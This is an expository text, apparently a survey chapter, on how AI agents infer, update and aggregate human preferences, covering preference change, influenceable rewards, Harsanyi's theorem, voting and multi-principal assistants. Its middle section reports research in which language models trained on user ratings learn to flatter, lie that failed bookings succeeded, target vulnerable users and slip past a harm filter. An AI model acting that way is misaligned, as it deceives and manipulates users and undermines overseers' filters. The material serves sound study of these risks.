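Suppose Ana takes the bus to every meeting for a year and then flies twice in a row. Her agent has three explanations to consider:

- Her preferences are the same as ever, and the agent misjudged them. Perhaps she always valued speed, but the earlier meetings started late enough for the bus.
- She has learned a fact. She now knows that the bus often runs late, so she flies to get what she always wanted.
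- Her values have changed. She believes the same things about the bus as before but cares more about speed.

When a traveller stops taking the bus, the planner's response should depend on why. If the planner had misjudged her preferences, it should reinterpret her old trips. If she learned something new about the bus, it should expect her to switch back when the bus improves. If her values changed, it should give her old trips less weight.

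Most of the models described so far allow only the first explanation, because they keep θ fixed. Suppose w is either 0.9 or 0.1, each equally likely at first, and Ana is Boltzmann-rational with β = 2. After ten bus trips and two flights, an agent that assumes w never changes is still more than 99.9% sure that w is 0.9, and it would take ten flights in all to bring that back to 50%. If the agent assumes a 5% chance that w switches from one trip to the next, its probability that w is 0.9 falls from 99% to 75% after one flight and 35% after two. But two flights booked by accident would mislead it just as quickly.

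The agent also needs a model of Ana's beliefs so that it can tell whether she has learned new facts or her values have changed. If she returns to the bus when she hears that it now runs on time, her values probably didn't change. The agent can also ask whether she would have flown last year if she had known about the delays. Her answer suggests whether she has only learned something (yes) or now has different values (no).

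In practice, it is difficult to separate changes in people's values from other changes in how they rate things. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that methods for learning rewards also pick up beliefs, biases and passing states such as hunger. Someone who has just eaten breakfast will give a second one a low rating, but few people would call that a change of values.

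### A rule for revising preferences

In *Preference Change* (2015), Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues give a formal account based on CP-nets, which rank the values of each variable without numbers. They call a preference extrinsic if it depends on beliefs about what leads to what, and intrinsic if it doesn't. Someone who eats fish only to lower their cholesterol has an extrinsic preference for fish.

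Extrinsic preferences can change with the facts. In one example, a shopper prefers driving to taking the bus, then finds that all the car parks are full. The model assigns utilities that fit the CP-net and multiplies them by the new probabilities. Suppose reaching the shops has a utility of 10 by car and 8 by bus, and the chance of getting there by car falls from 90% to 50%, while the bus stays at 90%. The car's expected utility falls from 9 to 5 and the bus's remains 7.2, so the bus now ranks first. The model would normally produce this switch, but not always, because a CP-net doesn't record how much better one option is than another. If driving had a utility of 20, it would still rank first.

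Intrinsic preferences can change when someone discovers a new option. For example, a diner who prefers fish to soup might taste turmeric for the first time and from then on prefer soup if it contains turmeric. Intrinsic preferences can also change without a discovery. A smoker who quits so that friends will stop nagging may crave cigarettes at first but find them unpleasant months later.

When a new preference arrives, the model revises the old ones in four steps:

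1. It works out what the old rankings imply and checks whether the new preference contradicts them.
2. If it does, the model looks for the smallest set of old rankings it could give up to remove the contradiction.
3. If several sets are equally small, it gives up rankings that depend on other preferences before those that other preferences depend on.
4. If there is still a tie, it keeps only the rankings that survive under every remaining option. It then adds the new preference.

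Suppose Ana prefers the bus to the train and the train to the plane, and then says she prefers the plane to the bus. Dropping either old preference would remove the contradiction, but the agent has no reason to keep one rather than the other, so it drops both and keeps only the new one. The agent loses less in the turmeric example, because it keeps the diner's preference for fish whenever there is no turmeric.

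The rule keeps the rankings consistent, but a new preference always overrides any earlier one it conflicts with. It would treat a slip of the tongue, a considered change of mind and a successful sales pitch the same way. Cadilhac and colleagues deliberately do not consider what causes a change.

Cadilhac and colleagues take two cases from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn that show why the cause of a preference change can matter. One person is keen to book a holiday but could sleep on it, with a 50% chance of no longer wanting it in the morning. Another is at a market and doesn't want to buy anything, but could listen to the hawkers, with a 50% chance that they persuade him to buy something. The two decisions have the same structure, yet it seems wise to sleep on the holiday and to ignore the hawkers. Cadilhac and colleagues distinguish the cases by adding a preference for not acting on impulse.

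### When the assistant can change what people want

An AI assistant can be in the hawkers' position, since its own actions may change what a person wants. Carroll and colleagues model this with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It has the states and actions of an ordinary MDP, together with:

- a set Θ of reward parameters;
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each θ;
- a transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of the next state and the next reward parameter together.

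The assistant's actions can therefore alter θ, which here covers everything in the person's mind that affects their judgments. Each reward function can rate any step, including steps at which the person has a different θ, so someone can object now to a future in which they would be happily manipulated. In the model, θ and the way it changes are known, so the difficulties below don't come from uncertainty about preferences.

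In the main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his original outlook. The table shows how Bob rates each action under each outlook.

| Bob's outlook | Do nothing | Show the content |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the designers add up Bob's ratings, using the preferences he has at each step. Over ten steps, doing nothing earns 100 in total. Showing the content every time loses 100 once and then earns 100 nine times, for a total of 800. Influencing Bob scores higher whenever there are at least three steps.

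The designers could instead apply Bob's initial ratings to every step. The assistant would then leave him alone if he starts with his original outlook, but keep showing him the content if he starts as a conspiracy theorist. If he later changed his mind, the assistant would change it back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob for his preferences again later may not help, because by then he would ask for more of the same content.

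Modellers usually add anything that affects rewards to the state, but this doesn't settle whose ratings should count. If θ is part of the state, the natural choice is to rate each step by the current θ, which favours converting Bob.

Rating steps as they happen can even favour a plan that the person would reject under either outlook. Suppose someone rates doing nothing at 5 and influence at 0, but after being influenced rates them at 25 and 20. Doing nothing is rated 5 higher under both outlooks, but influence raises both ratings by 20, so over ten steps the highest-scoring plan earns 185, while doing nothing earns 50. This calculation assumes that ratings are comparable across outlooks, which the utility theorem doesn't justify, just as it doesn't justify comparing Ana's utilities with Ben's.

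### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose ratings count.

| Objective | How it rates a plan | What it protects | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by the person's θ at that step | The person's experience at each moment | Favours making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Every step by the θ at the end | Judgments made with hindsight | Ignores all earlier objections |
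| Initial reward | Every step by the θ at the start | Present wishes | Locks in those wishes, and may make the person unhappy later |
| Natural-shifts reward | Each step by the θ the person would have had without the assistant | Changes that would have happened anyway | Gives no credit for better changes, and can still favour harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but only for plans that leave θ's natural course unchanged | Freedom from influence | Rules out good influence, and often leaves only inaction |
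| Myopic reward | Only the next step, by the current θ | Against slow, long-term manipulation | Misses long-term costs, and makes the assistant less capable |
| Privileged reward | Every step by one chosen θ | The judgment that designers trust most | Someone has to choose θ |
| ParetoUD | By every θ the person could have, compared with inaction | Every outlook the person could have | Often leaves only inaction |

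Even with a single step, the final reward objective favours showing Bob the content. Doing so makes him a conspiracy theorist, who rates that step at 100, while doing nothing earns 10. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF resembles this objective, because raters judge a response after it has had a chance to persuade them.

Five of the objectives fail in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. An assistant that maximises initial reward encourages him to become one and keeps encouraging him even when he hates it and rates each step at −10. Maximising natural-shifts reward gives the same result, because he would have stayed ambitious without the assistant, as does maximising privileged reward if the designers choose the θ that represents his ambitious preferences. An assistant that maximises myopic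 reward also encourages him at every step, and one that maximises final reward does so at every step but the last.

Maximising myopic reward protects Bob, because showing him the content immediately reduces reward by 100. But it also favours clickbait, which attracts readers now and makes them trust later recommendations less. A recommender that plans further ahead would avoid clickbait, but might gain reward by changing its users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for settings with two reward functions, predictable effects and an irreversible change. In these settings, maximising real-time reward over a long enough horizon favours causing the change if the person's long-run average rating would be higher after it than any plan could achieve without it.

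ParetoUD considers only plans that are at least as good as inaction under every θ the person could have. Among these, it picks one for which any alternative that is better under one θ is worse under another. It would allow a tutor to change a pupil's interests if the pupil would rate this favourably both before and after the change, but for Bob it allows only inaction.

A better formula may not solve the problem, as another example shows. Diana is tired and on the sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. Her ratings are the same as Bob's. She hates being nudged while she is tired, but once energised she is glad of it and wants the nudges to continue. The two models are mathematically identical, so any objective that depends only on the model's structure must treat them alike. Yet many people who would object to converting Bob would approve of nudging Diana.

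Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off. Designers can restrict an assistant to clear improvements and accept that it will often do nothing, or they can decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk deciding wrongly. The paper's examples are small and use invented payoffs, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. "Doing nothing" can also be hard to define, since a news recommender always has to show something.

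### Consent, endorsement and legitimate change

Parfit argued in the 1980s that we can't judge a life from outside time, because we make every evaluation at some point in time. Carroll and colleagues compare initial reward to what Parfit called the present-aim theory, which says that people should act on their current aims without giving special weight to future ones. The rival self-interest theory says they should do what is best for them in the long run, even if it conflicts with what they want now.

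Some later philosophers, including L. A. Paul, argue that there is no rational basis for a choice that changes who you are, because the choice also changes the standard you judge it by. Richard Pettigrew replies that people can take a weighted average of their different selves' utilities. With Bob's payoffs, this average favours converting him if his conspiracy-theorist self gets more than about 35% of the weight, as it would with equal weights. Someone still has to set the weights, as they do when an agent serves several people.

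Another reply is to rely on consent. Diana could authorise her trainer in the morning to nudge her in the evening. But consent can conflict over time too. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Her first instruction is pointless if the assistant always follows the latest one, but she can't change her mind if it never does. Bob could also consent to more conspiracy content once he believed the conspiracies. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people rate changes in θ directly, which their model allows only indirectly.

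Paul and Sunstein propose that a nudge is legitimate if people judge themselves better off after it. Pettigrew objects that a manipulative nudge could itself cause people to endorse it, and asks for agreement both before and after. ParetoUD extends this test to whole plans. It protects Bob, but it also stops the trainer from nudging Diana while she is tired. A different test uses what people would endorse if they were better informed and thought more clearly. This is a form of privileged reward, and no assistant can observe that idealised state of mind.

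The planner could instead judge whether a change is legitimate by how it happens. It seems acceptable to change someone's preferences through accurate information and open argument, but not through deception or pressure. The planner could then treat Bob and Diana differently, because it would be using information that their payoffs leave out. It would need a record of what the assistant did, what the person could see and whether that information was true. Philosophers still disagree about which processes are legitimate, but some cases are fairly clear. Ana's agent can tell her that the bus is often late, even if this changes what she books, but it shouldn't choose which facts to mention based on which bookings are easiest to make.

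### Do systems trained on user feedback influence users?

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a personalised system gradually shifts users' preferences towards its own objectives while appearing to serve them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests whether ordinary training on user ratings creates manipulative behaviour.

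They trained Llama-3-8B, a small language model, in simulated conversations with about 128,000 different openings. Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, they labelled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs down. They then trained the model on these labels and repeated the process.

| Task | What users rated highly | What the model learned |
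|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage the wish |
| Booking with a faulty tool | Not hearing about the error | To say the booking had worked, or to discourage the user from booking |
| Advice about a risky activity | Conversations after they had tried it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

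These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had behaved well in nearly all the tasks. They also appeared in three models from another family, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

The model also learned to target the users who would reward bad behaviour. In the therapy task, it did so even when they made up only 2% of users, and it behaved normally with the rest. In that experiment, a profile described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. In another experiment, both kinds of user started with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only from how the conversation developed. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, the researchers' summary, suggests that the number of vulnerable users in the training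 data may matter more than their share.

Common safeguards helped only partly. Adding safety examples had little effect, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often reduced the problem, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of them instead, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little or no change after training.

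Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, whom they designed to reward harmful behaviour. The experiment shows that a model can learn to find and exploit such people, but not how common they are. It also provides little evidence about lasting changes in values. The researchers call the behaviour "feedback gaming", because the model mostly exploited how users already gave ratings. The advice task comes closest to influence, since undecided users became more likely to act. But the simulation made these users enjoy the result, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. Most conversations lasted only one or two turns. Training on up to ten turns was unstable and did not produce much more harm.

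*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) directly measured changes in people's beliefs about public policy and attitudes to financial risk, among other outcomes. It found that people were more likely to reverse their beliefs when models were explicitly instructed to manipulate them. This is evidence that models can change people's minds when told to, but it doesn't show that training on user feedback teaches them to do so.

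An assistant designed to avoid influence would have to predict how its actions will change people. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), language models predicted how far people's beliefs shifted in potentially manipulative conversations. Their predictions had correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5 with the actual shifts, which accounts for roughly 9% to 25% of the variation, and they were systematically wrong about the size of the shifts. Existing prompts for detecting manipulation did not track the shifts. Objectives such as constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD need much better predictions, because they have to compare what a person would want with and without the assistant.

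## How can one agent act for several people?

Ana and Ben now have to travel together, and one agent books the trip for both. Ana's w is 0.9, so she cares mostly about cheapness, while Ben's is 0.1. The agent knows both numbers but still has to decide how much each person's preferences count.

| Option | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Sum | Sum if Ben's utilities are tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
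| Bus | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Train | 0.6 | 0.6 | **1.2** | 2.4 |
| Plane | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | **2.8** |

If the agent adds up the utilities, it books the train, which is nobody's favourite. If it triples Ben's utilities before adding, it books the plane. The utility theorem doesn't fix the scale of a person's utilities, so the tripled numbers describe Ben's preferences equally well. The agent books the train only if a unit of Ben's utility counts for between 0.6 and 1.67 times as much as a unit of Ana's.

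### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding utilities in the first place. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states its three conditions:

- Each person's preferences among lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility.
- The overall ranking, here the agent's, satisfies them too.
- If everyone finds lottery A at least as good as lottery B, the agent ranks A at least as high. If someone also strictly prefers A, the agent ranks A strictly higher. This is the Pareto condition.

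If all three hold, the agent must rank lotteries by the expected value of a weighted sum, a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ, with all weights positive.

In outline, the proof starts with two lotteries that give each person the same expected utility. Everyone is indifferent between them, so the agent must be too, and its ranking can therefore depend only on people's expected utilities. A fifty-fifty mixture of any two lotteries gives each person the average of their two expected utilities, and the same must hold for the agent. The agent's expected utility must therefore be a linear function of people's expected utilities, and the Pareto condition makes the weights positive. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, which later proofs avoid. According to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), the conclusion still holds approximately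 if the agent violates the Pareto condition only slightly.

An agent that doesn't add utilities can choose an option that everyone likes less than another. Suppose Ana and Ben can toss a coin between the bus and the plane, or take a slow, expensive minibus worth 0.2 to each of them. An agent that maximises the expected utility of whoever ends up worse off will choose the minibus, because the coin toss always leaves one of them with 0.1. But Ana and Ben each expect 0.5 from the coin toss, so both prefer it.

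Some people would defend the minibus, and Greaves notes that anyone who values equality for its own sake has a principled reason to reject the Pareto condition for gambles. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond questioned a different condition, the independence axiom. An agent that adds utilities is indifferent between the bus, the plane and a coin toss between them, because each has a total of 1.0. Many people would say the coin toss is fairer because it gives both travellers a chance, but an agent that preferred it for that reason would violate the axiom.

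### Comparing one person's gain with another's

Harsanyi's conditions are compatible with any positive weights on people's utilities. Greaves concludes that the theorem supports at most a weighted sum of people's well-being. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) adds that the theorem can't guarantee equal weights unless the scale of each person's utilities is already meaningful.

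Amartya Sen and John Weymark question whether these utilities measure well-being at all. The agent can use the gambles Ana accepts to work out how much she values the train, but her choices may also reflect how she feels about risk. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to adopt this one. This reply may answer the objection for each person separately, but it doesn't help the agent compare Ana's well-being with Ben's.

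Economists have long disagreed about whether it makes sense to compare different people's utilities. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) contrasts Harsanyi with Kenneth Arrow, who wrote in 1951 that such comparisons have "no meaning". Yet people often make rough comparisons, for example when they give up a seat to someone who needs it more.

To add utilities, an agent has to know how one person's gains compare with another's losses, such as whether Ben gains more from switching from the train to the plane than Ana loses. It doesn't need to know which of them is better off overall, because adding a constant to all of one person's utilities never changes which option has the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* calls comparisons of gains and losses "unit comparisons" and comparisons of how well off people are "level comparisons". A rule that favours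 the worst-off person requires level comparisons.

A common way to set the weights is to give each person's best option a 1 and their worst a 0. Ana and Ben's agent would still book the train, with a total of 1.25 against 1 for each of the others. But this method gives someone who barely cares as much influence as someone with a lot at stake. Its result also depends on which options are available. If the plane is full, Ana's scores become 1 for the bus and 0 for the train, Ben's are the reverse, and the two options tie, even though neither has changed.

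*Quantifying Inefficiency* derives unique weights from preferences alone, while *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* derives equal weights by assuming that each person has a comparable extreme alternative outside the current options. Harsanyi's conditions allow any positive weights, so both proposals need further assumptions that people may not all accept.

### Why people might misreport

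If the agent relies on the utilities people report, Ben can gain by exaggerating. By tripling his, he gets the plane, which is really worth 0.9 to him, instead of the train, which is worth 0.6. Ana can then triple hers to bring back the train, and each has a reason to exaggerate more than the other.

Asking people only for rankings removes the scale, but they can still have an incentive to misreport. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 15 people rank four options, which earn four points for each first place, three for each second place, and so on. If everyone is honest, option C beats option A by 52 points to 51. One voter, whose true ranking is B, A, C, D, prefers A to C and can make A win by 52 to 51 by reporting A, B, D, C.

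Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that this problem is very general. No rule for choosing an option from people's rankings can have all of these properties:

- People may submit any ranking.
- The rule always picks exactly one winner.
- At least three options can win.
- No single person always gets their favourite among the options that can win.
- Nobody can ever gain by misreporting.

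In 1978 Gibbard extended the result to rules that use chance. If honesty is always everyone's best strategy, the rule must choose at random among rules that each either let one person decide or allow only two outcomes. For example, the agent could toss a coin to pick Ana or Ben and then book that person's favourite. Neither could gain by lying, but each would get 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 both would get from the train.

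Honesty is easier to achieve if the agent knows something about people's preferences in advance. In the travel example, the train is never anyone's worst option, whatever their w. So if we line up the options from slowest to fastest, everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. With an odd number of travellers, the agent can book the median traveller's favourite, and nobody can gain by lying. Suppose Eva, whose favourite is the train, joins Ana and Ben. The agent books the train, and Ben can't move the median towards the plane because his favourite is already on the fast side of it. The agent could instead charge people for the losses their reports cause others, but this works only if money is an acceptable way to settle the matter.

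### Learning from what people do themselves

An agent that watches people instead of asking them faces the same problem. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to several people, each with their own reward function. The assistant tries to maximise the sum of their rewards, but each person cares only about their own, so the players no longer share a goal. In the version the paper studies most closely, the assistant first watches people act for themselves, then acts for all of them.

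Suppose the assistant decides what to spend on hotel rooms by averaging what Ana and Ben spend on their own trips. Ana likes to spend 40 euros a night and Ben 100, so the average is 70 if both spend what they like. If Ben books a room for 160 euros instead, the average becomes 100, which is what he wants. Fickinger and colleagues show that people can manipulate a standard method of inverse reinforcement learning in a similar way, and that a computer can quickly calculate the best misleading behaviour.

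However, Ben has to pay for the expensive room. Suppose each person's total reward is k times the reward from their own choice, plus the reward from what the assistant does. A larger k means that their own choice matters more. Let M be the highest possible reward, with 0 as the lowest, and let g be the smallest difference between anyone's best option and a worse one. For a single choice, misleading the assistant costs a person at least k × g and gains them at most M. Honesty is therefore the best strategy, whatever rule the assistant uses, if

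k > M ÷ g.

If all rewards are whole numbers, g is at least 1, so it is enough for k to exceed M.

Suppose five colleagues each take a trip alone, and the assistant then books a group trip using the option chosen most often, or the cheaper option if there is a tie. Two colleagues share Ana's preferences and take the bus, and two share Ben's and take the plane. Eva's w is 0.45, so she takes the train, which is worth 0.6 to her, compared with 0.55 for the plane and 0.45 for the bus.

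| Eva's own trip | Worth to her | Group trip | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train (honest) | 0.60 | Bus | 0.45 |
| Plane (misleading) | 0.55 | Plane | 0.55 |

Taking the plane leaves Eva 0.05 worse off on her own trip and 0.10 better off on the group trip, so she will be honest if her own trip matters more than twice as much as the group trip. The general condition is much stricter because it has to cover every rule the assistant might use and everything the others might do. With M at 0.9 and g at 0.05, it requires k to be above 18.

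Smaller values of k can still reduce lying. Fickinger and colleagues consider three people voting on three options, with random tie-breaks and utilities that add up to 1 for each person. If only the result of the vote matters, one third of the possible utility functions can give a voter a reason to lie. If the voter's own choice matters as much as the group's, the share falls to one ninth.

People can also reveal their preferences through repeated choices. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, an earlier paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) analyse an assistant that treats each person's most frequent choice as a vote. To cast a false vote, a person has to make the wrong choice about half the time. If they make T choices before the assistant acts once, they lose at least about g × T ÷ 2 by doing this, so they do better by choosing honestly when T is above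 2M ÷ g. For Eva, that means more than 36 trips.

People therefore have to do much of the work before the assistant can rely on what it sees. An assistant that books fifty group trips after watching each person take one trip gives them little reason to be honest. Fickinger and colleagues point to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and began making racist remarks within a day. They argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where sending offensive messages would have had consequences.

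Even honest behaviour may not reveal the best compromise. If Ana always takes the bus and Ben always takes the plane, the assistant never sees either of them choose the train. One proposed solution is to let each person's choice take effect only the first time they make it, which encourages them to work down their list of preferences. In a simplified model with n options, the best possible total utility is then at most on the order of √(n log n) times the average total that the assistant achieves. The earlier paper's version assumes an answer to the problem of comparing people, because it requires each person's utilities to add up to the same amount.

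### When principals disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose Ana and Ben are travelling on Friday, and their agent will first see whether it rains on Monday. Monday's weather doesn't affect the trip, but Ana thinks the chance of rain is 0.8 and Ben thinks it is 0.2.

The agent could take the bus if it rains and the plane if it doesn't. Ana expects a utility of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 from this plan, and Ben also expects 0.74. Both therefore prefer it to the train, which is worth 0.6 to each. But an agent that adds their utilities with fixed weights can't follow this plan, because no single pair of weights makes the bus the best choice when it rains and the plane the best when it doesn't.

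Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, works out what the agent has to do instead. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another, with each judging by their own beliefs. To follow such a policy, the agent must use each principal's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that principal. After each observation o, it must also adjust the weights:

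new weight of principal i ∝ old weight of principal i × Pᵢ(o | actions so far).

Suppose Ana and Ben start with equal weights and it rains. Ana gave rain a probability of 0.8 and Ben gave it 0.2, so their weights become 0.8 and 0.2. The weighted sum is now 0.74 for the bus, 0.6 for the train and 0.26 for the plane, so the agent books the bus. If it had stayed dry, Ana's weight would have become 0.2 and Ben's 0.8, and the agent would have booked the plane.

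The formula looks like Bayes' rule because the proof turns the problem into an ordinary POMDP. An imaginary coin toss, hidden from the agent, decides at the start whether Ana's or Ben's beliefs and utilities are correct. The initial weights are the probabilities of the two results. The best policy for this POMDP is Pareto-optimal for Ana and Ben, and the agent's changing belief about the coin gives their changing weights. If Ana and Ben agree on every probability, the weights never change and the result is Harsanyi's sum with fixed weights.

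Weights can also shift if people discount the future differently. If Ana's discount factor is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.8, Ana's weight relative to Ben's grows by a factor of about 3.2 over ten steps. The agent then has to track how long the plan has been running. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) argues that a reward based only on the present state is not enough.

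### Would people accept shifting weights?

Critch interprets the shifting weights as a bet that each principal expects to win. If the agent does not settle such bets, it passes up plans that both principals would prefer at the start, which could make them less willing to share an agent. Critch is particularly concerned that countries might fail to agree on a shared AI system and race to build competing ones.

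However, Ana and Ben agree to the plan only because they disagree about the weather. If the true chance of rain is p, the plan is worth 0.1 + 0.8p to Ana and 0.9 − 0.8p to Ben. The two values always add up to 1.0, so at least one person gets 0.5 or less, compared with 0.6 from the train. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. Its example is two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning.

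Greaves cites an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people have authority over their own tastes, but their beliefs about facts don't deserve the same deference. An agent that followed this principle would use one set of probabilities and keep the weights fixed. But someone would have to choose the probabilities, and Ana might not want to share an agent whose forecasts she distrusts.

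People may also regret the agreement once they start losing. After five observations to which Ana assigned a probability of 0.8 and Ben 0.2, Ben's weight is only about 0.001. If something happens that he considered impossible, his weight falls to zero and never recovers. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) acknowledges that the benefits depend on whether the principals uphold the agreement after the bets are settled. Business partners who knowingly accept the risk might do so, but a family seems less likely to agree that whoever predicts the weather badly should lose their say over holidays.

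The theorem also assumes that Ana and Ben know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In practice, Ben might ask why Ana is so confident and change his mind. Critch suggests that principals could trade information for influence, but leaves open how to arrange this and how to stop them from misreporting their beliefs.

### Bargaining, voting and contractualism

Other approaches avoid some of the problems with adding utilities, but they need different information and can lead to different choices. The table compares four rules for two groups that have to travel together. In these examples, everyone gets 0 if the group can't agree, and the agent picks one option rather than randomising between them.

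| Rule | What the agent needs to know | Ben and two people with w = 0.65 | Ben and nine people with w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up utilities | How people's gains and losses compare | Train | Bus |
| Nash bargaining | What each person gets without an agreement | Train | Bus |
| Majority vote | Each person's ranking | Bus | Bus |
| Favour the worst-off | How well off people are compared with one another | Train | Train |

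John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution maximises the product of people's gains over what they would get without an agreement. Tripling Ben's utilities triples every product, so he can't gain by exaggerating this way, and the agent doesn't need to compare his utilities with Ana's. But the result depends on what happens if they don't agree. If Ana and Ben would both get 0, the agent would choose the train, which has a product of 0.36, against 0.09 for the bus and the plane. If Ben could get 0.55 by travelling alone, it would choose the plane, with a product of 0.035 against 0.030 for the train. Critch notes that people therefore have a reason to exaggerate their alternatives. Nash's rule can also favour people who have good alternatives over those who badly need an agreement. Here a single agent applies the rule for everyone, but each person could instead have an agent that bargains for them.

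Voting requires only rankings, so it ignores how much people care. In the smaller group, the majority chooses the bus, which is only 0.05 better than the train for each of them but 0.5 worse for Ben. When there are only two options, the agent can maximise total utility by weighting each vote in proportion to what that voter has at stake. However, the agent then has to compare people's stakes, and people can exaggerate them.

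Combining rankings is difficult even when everyone is honest. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking while meeting three conditions: it respects unanimous preferences, it ranks any two options using only people's rankings of those two, and it has no dictator.

Contractualists look for principles that people could agree to live by. John Rawls imagined people choosing principles without knowing who they would be, and argued that they would choose ones that protect whoever is worst off. Harsanyi imagined people with an equal chance of being anyone, and concluded that they would maximise average utility. In the larger group, Harsanyi's approach leads to the bus, which has a total of 8.2 against the train's 6.0. A rule that gives priority to the worst-off person leads to the train,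 because Ben would get only 0.1 from the bus.

T. M. Scanlon's version is based on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. An agent could roughly approximate this by finding the largest loss that each option imposes on any one person, then choosing the option where that loss is smallest. Ben loses 0.5 if the group takes the bus instead of the train, and each of the others loses 0.3 if it takes the train, so the agent would book the train. It would do the same even if the group had nine hundred people like Ana. Whether this protects Ben fairly or gives him too much power is a moral question that a better model of his preferences can't settle.

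### Language-model agents with several users

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested how well 26 language models serve several people at once. The chat interfaces they used had a single role for "the user", so they put everyone's messages into that role and labelled each with the sender's name. The tests covered three tasks:

- In the instruction task, people with different levels of authority make requests that may conflict. The model has to choose which to follow and then carry them out.
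- In the access task, the model guards confidential information, such as salaries. It has to help authorised users while others try to trick it into revealing the information.
- In the meeting task, the model has to find a time that suits everyone who must attend, and some people reveal when they are free only if asked.

The table shows scores out of 100 for the four models with the highest averages.

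| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Protecting information | Helping authorised users | Scheduling meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

Conflicting requests made the instruction task harder. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% on compatible requests to 86.8% on conflicting ones. In the access task, GPT-5.6 Sol revealed almost nothing but often failed to help people entitled to the information. Some models protected information less well as conversations grew longer. Claude Sonnet 5's protection score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth.

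Yang and colleagues ran extra tests on four older models to see whether having several users caused the difficulty. In the meeting task, they kept the constraints the same but had one organiser speak for everyone. Success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points, so keeping track of separate people was a large part of the problem. The access task gave mixed results. When the other users were removed and only an attacker remained, Claude Sonnet 4.5's protection score rose from 78 to 90, but GPT-5.2's fell from 100 to 68.

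The access and meeting tasks used simulated users. In the meeting tasks, success fell by 3 to 28 points when a weaker model simulated the users, so the scores are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often they would succeed with real people.

Yang and colleagues also decided in advance how much each person counted. Authority settled conflicts between instructions, a list determined who could see confidential information, and everyone had equal weight in the meeting task. The study measures how well models follow a given rule, but not whether they can choose a fair one. When the prompt gave junior staff the highest authority, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, which suggests that it relied partly on job titles despite the stated rule. A booking agent with the same tendency might follow Ben's instructions because he is a director, even if their employer has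 said that Ana decides.

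## How well do AI agents represent people to one another?

Ana and Ben could also each use a delegate, an agent that deals with others on a person's behalf, and let the two delegates agree on a plan for the trip. Ana's delegate has to know what she wants and pursue it without revealing how far she would compromise, but it doesn't have to weigh her preferences against Ben's.

### From a person to a deal

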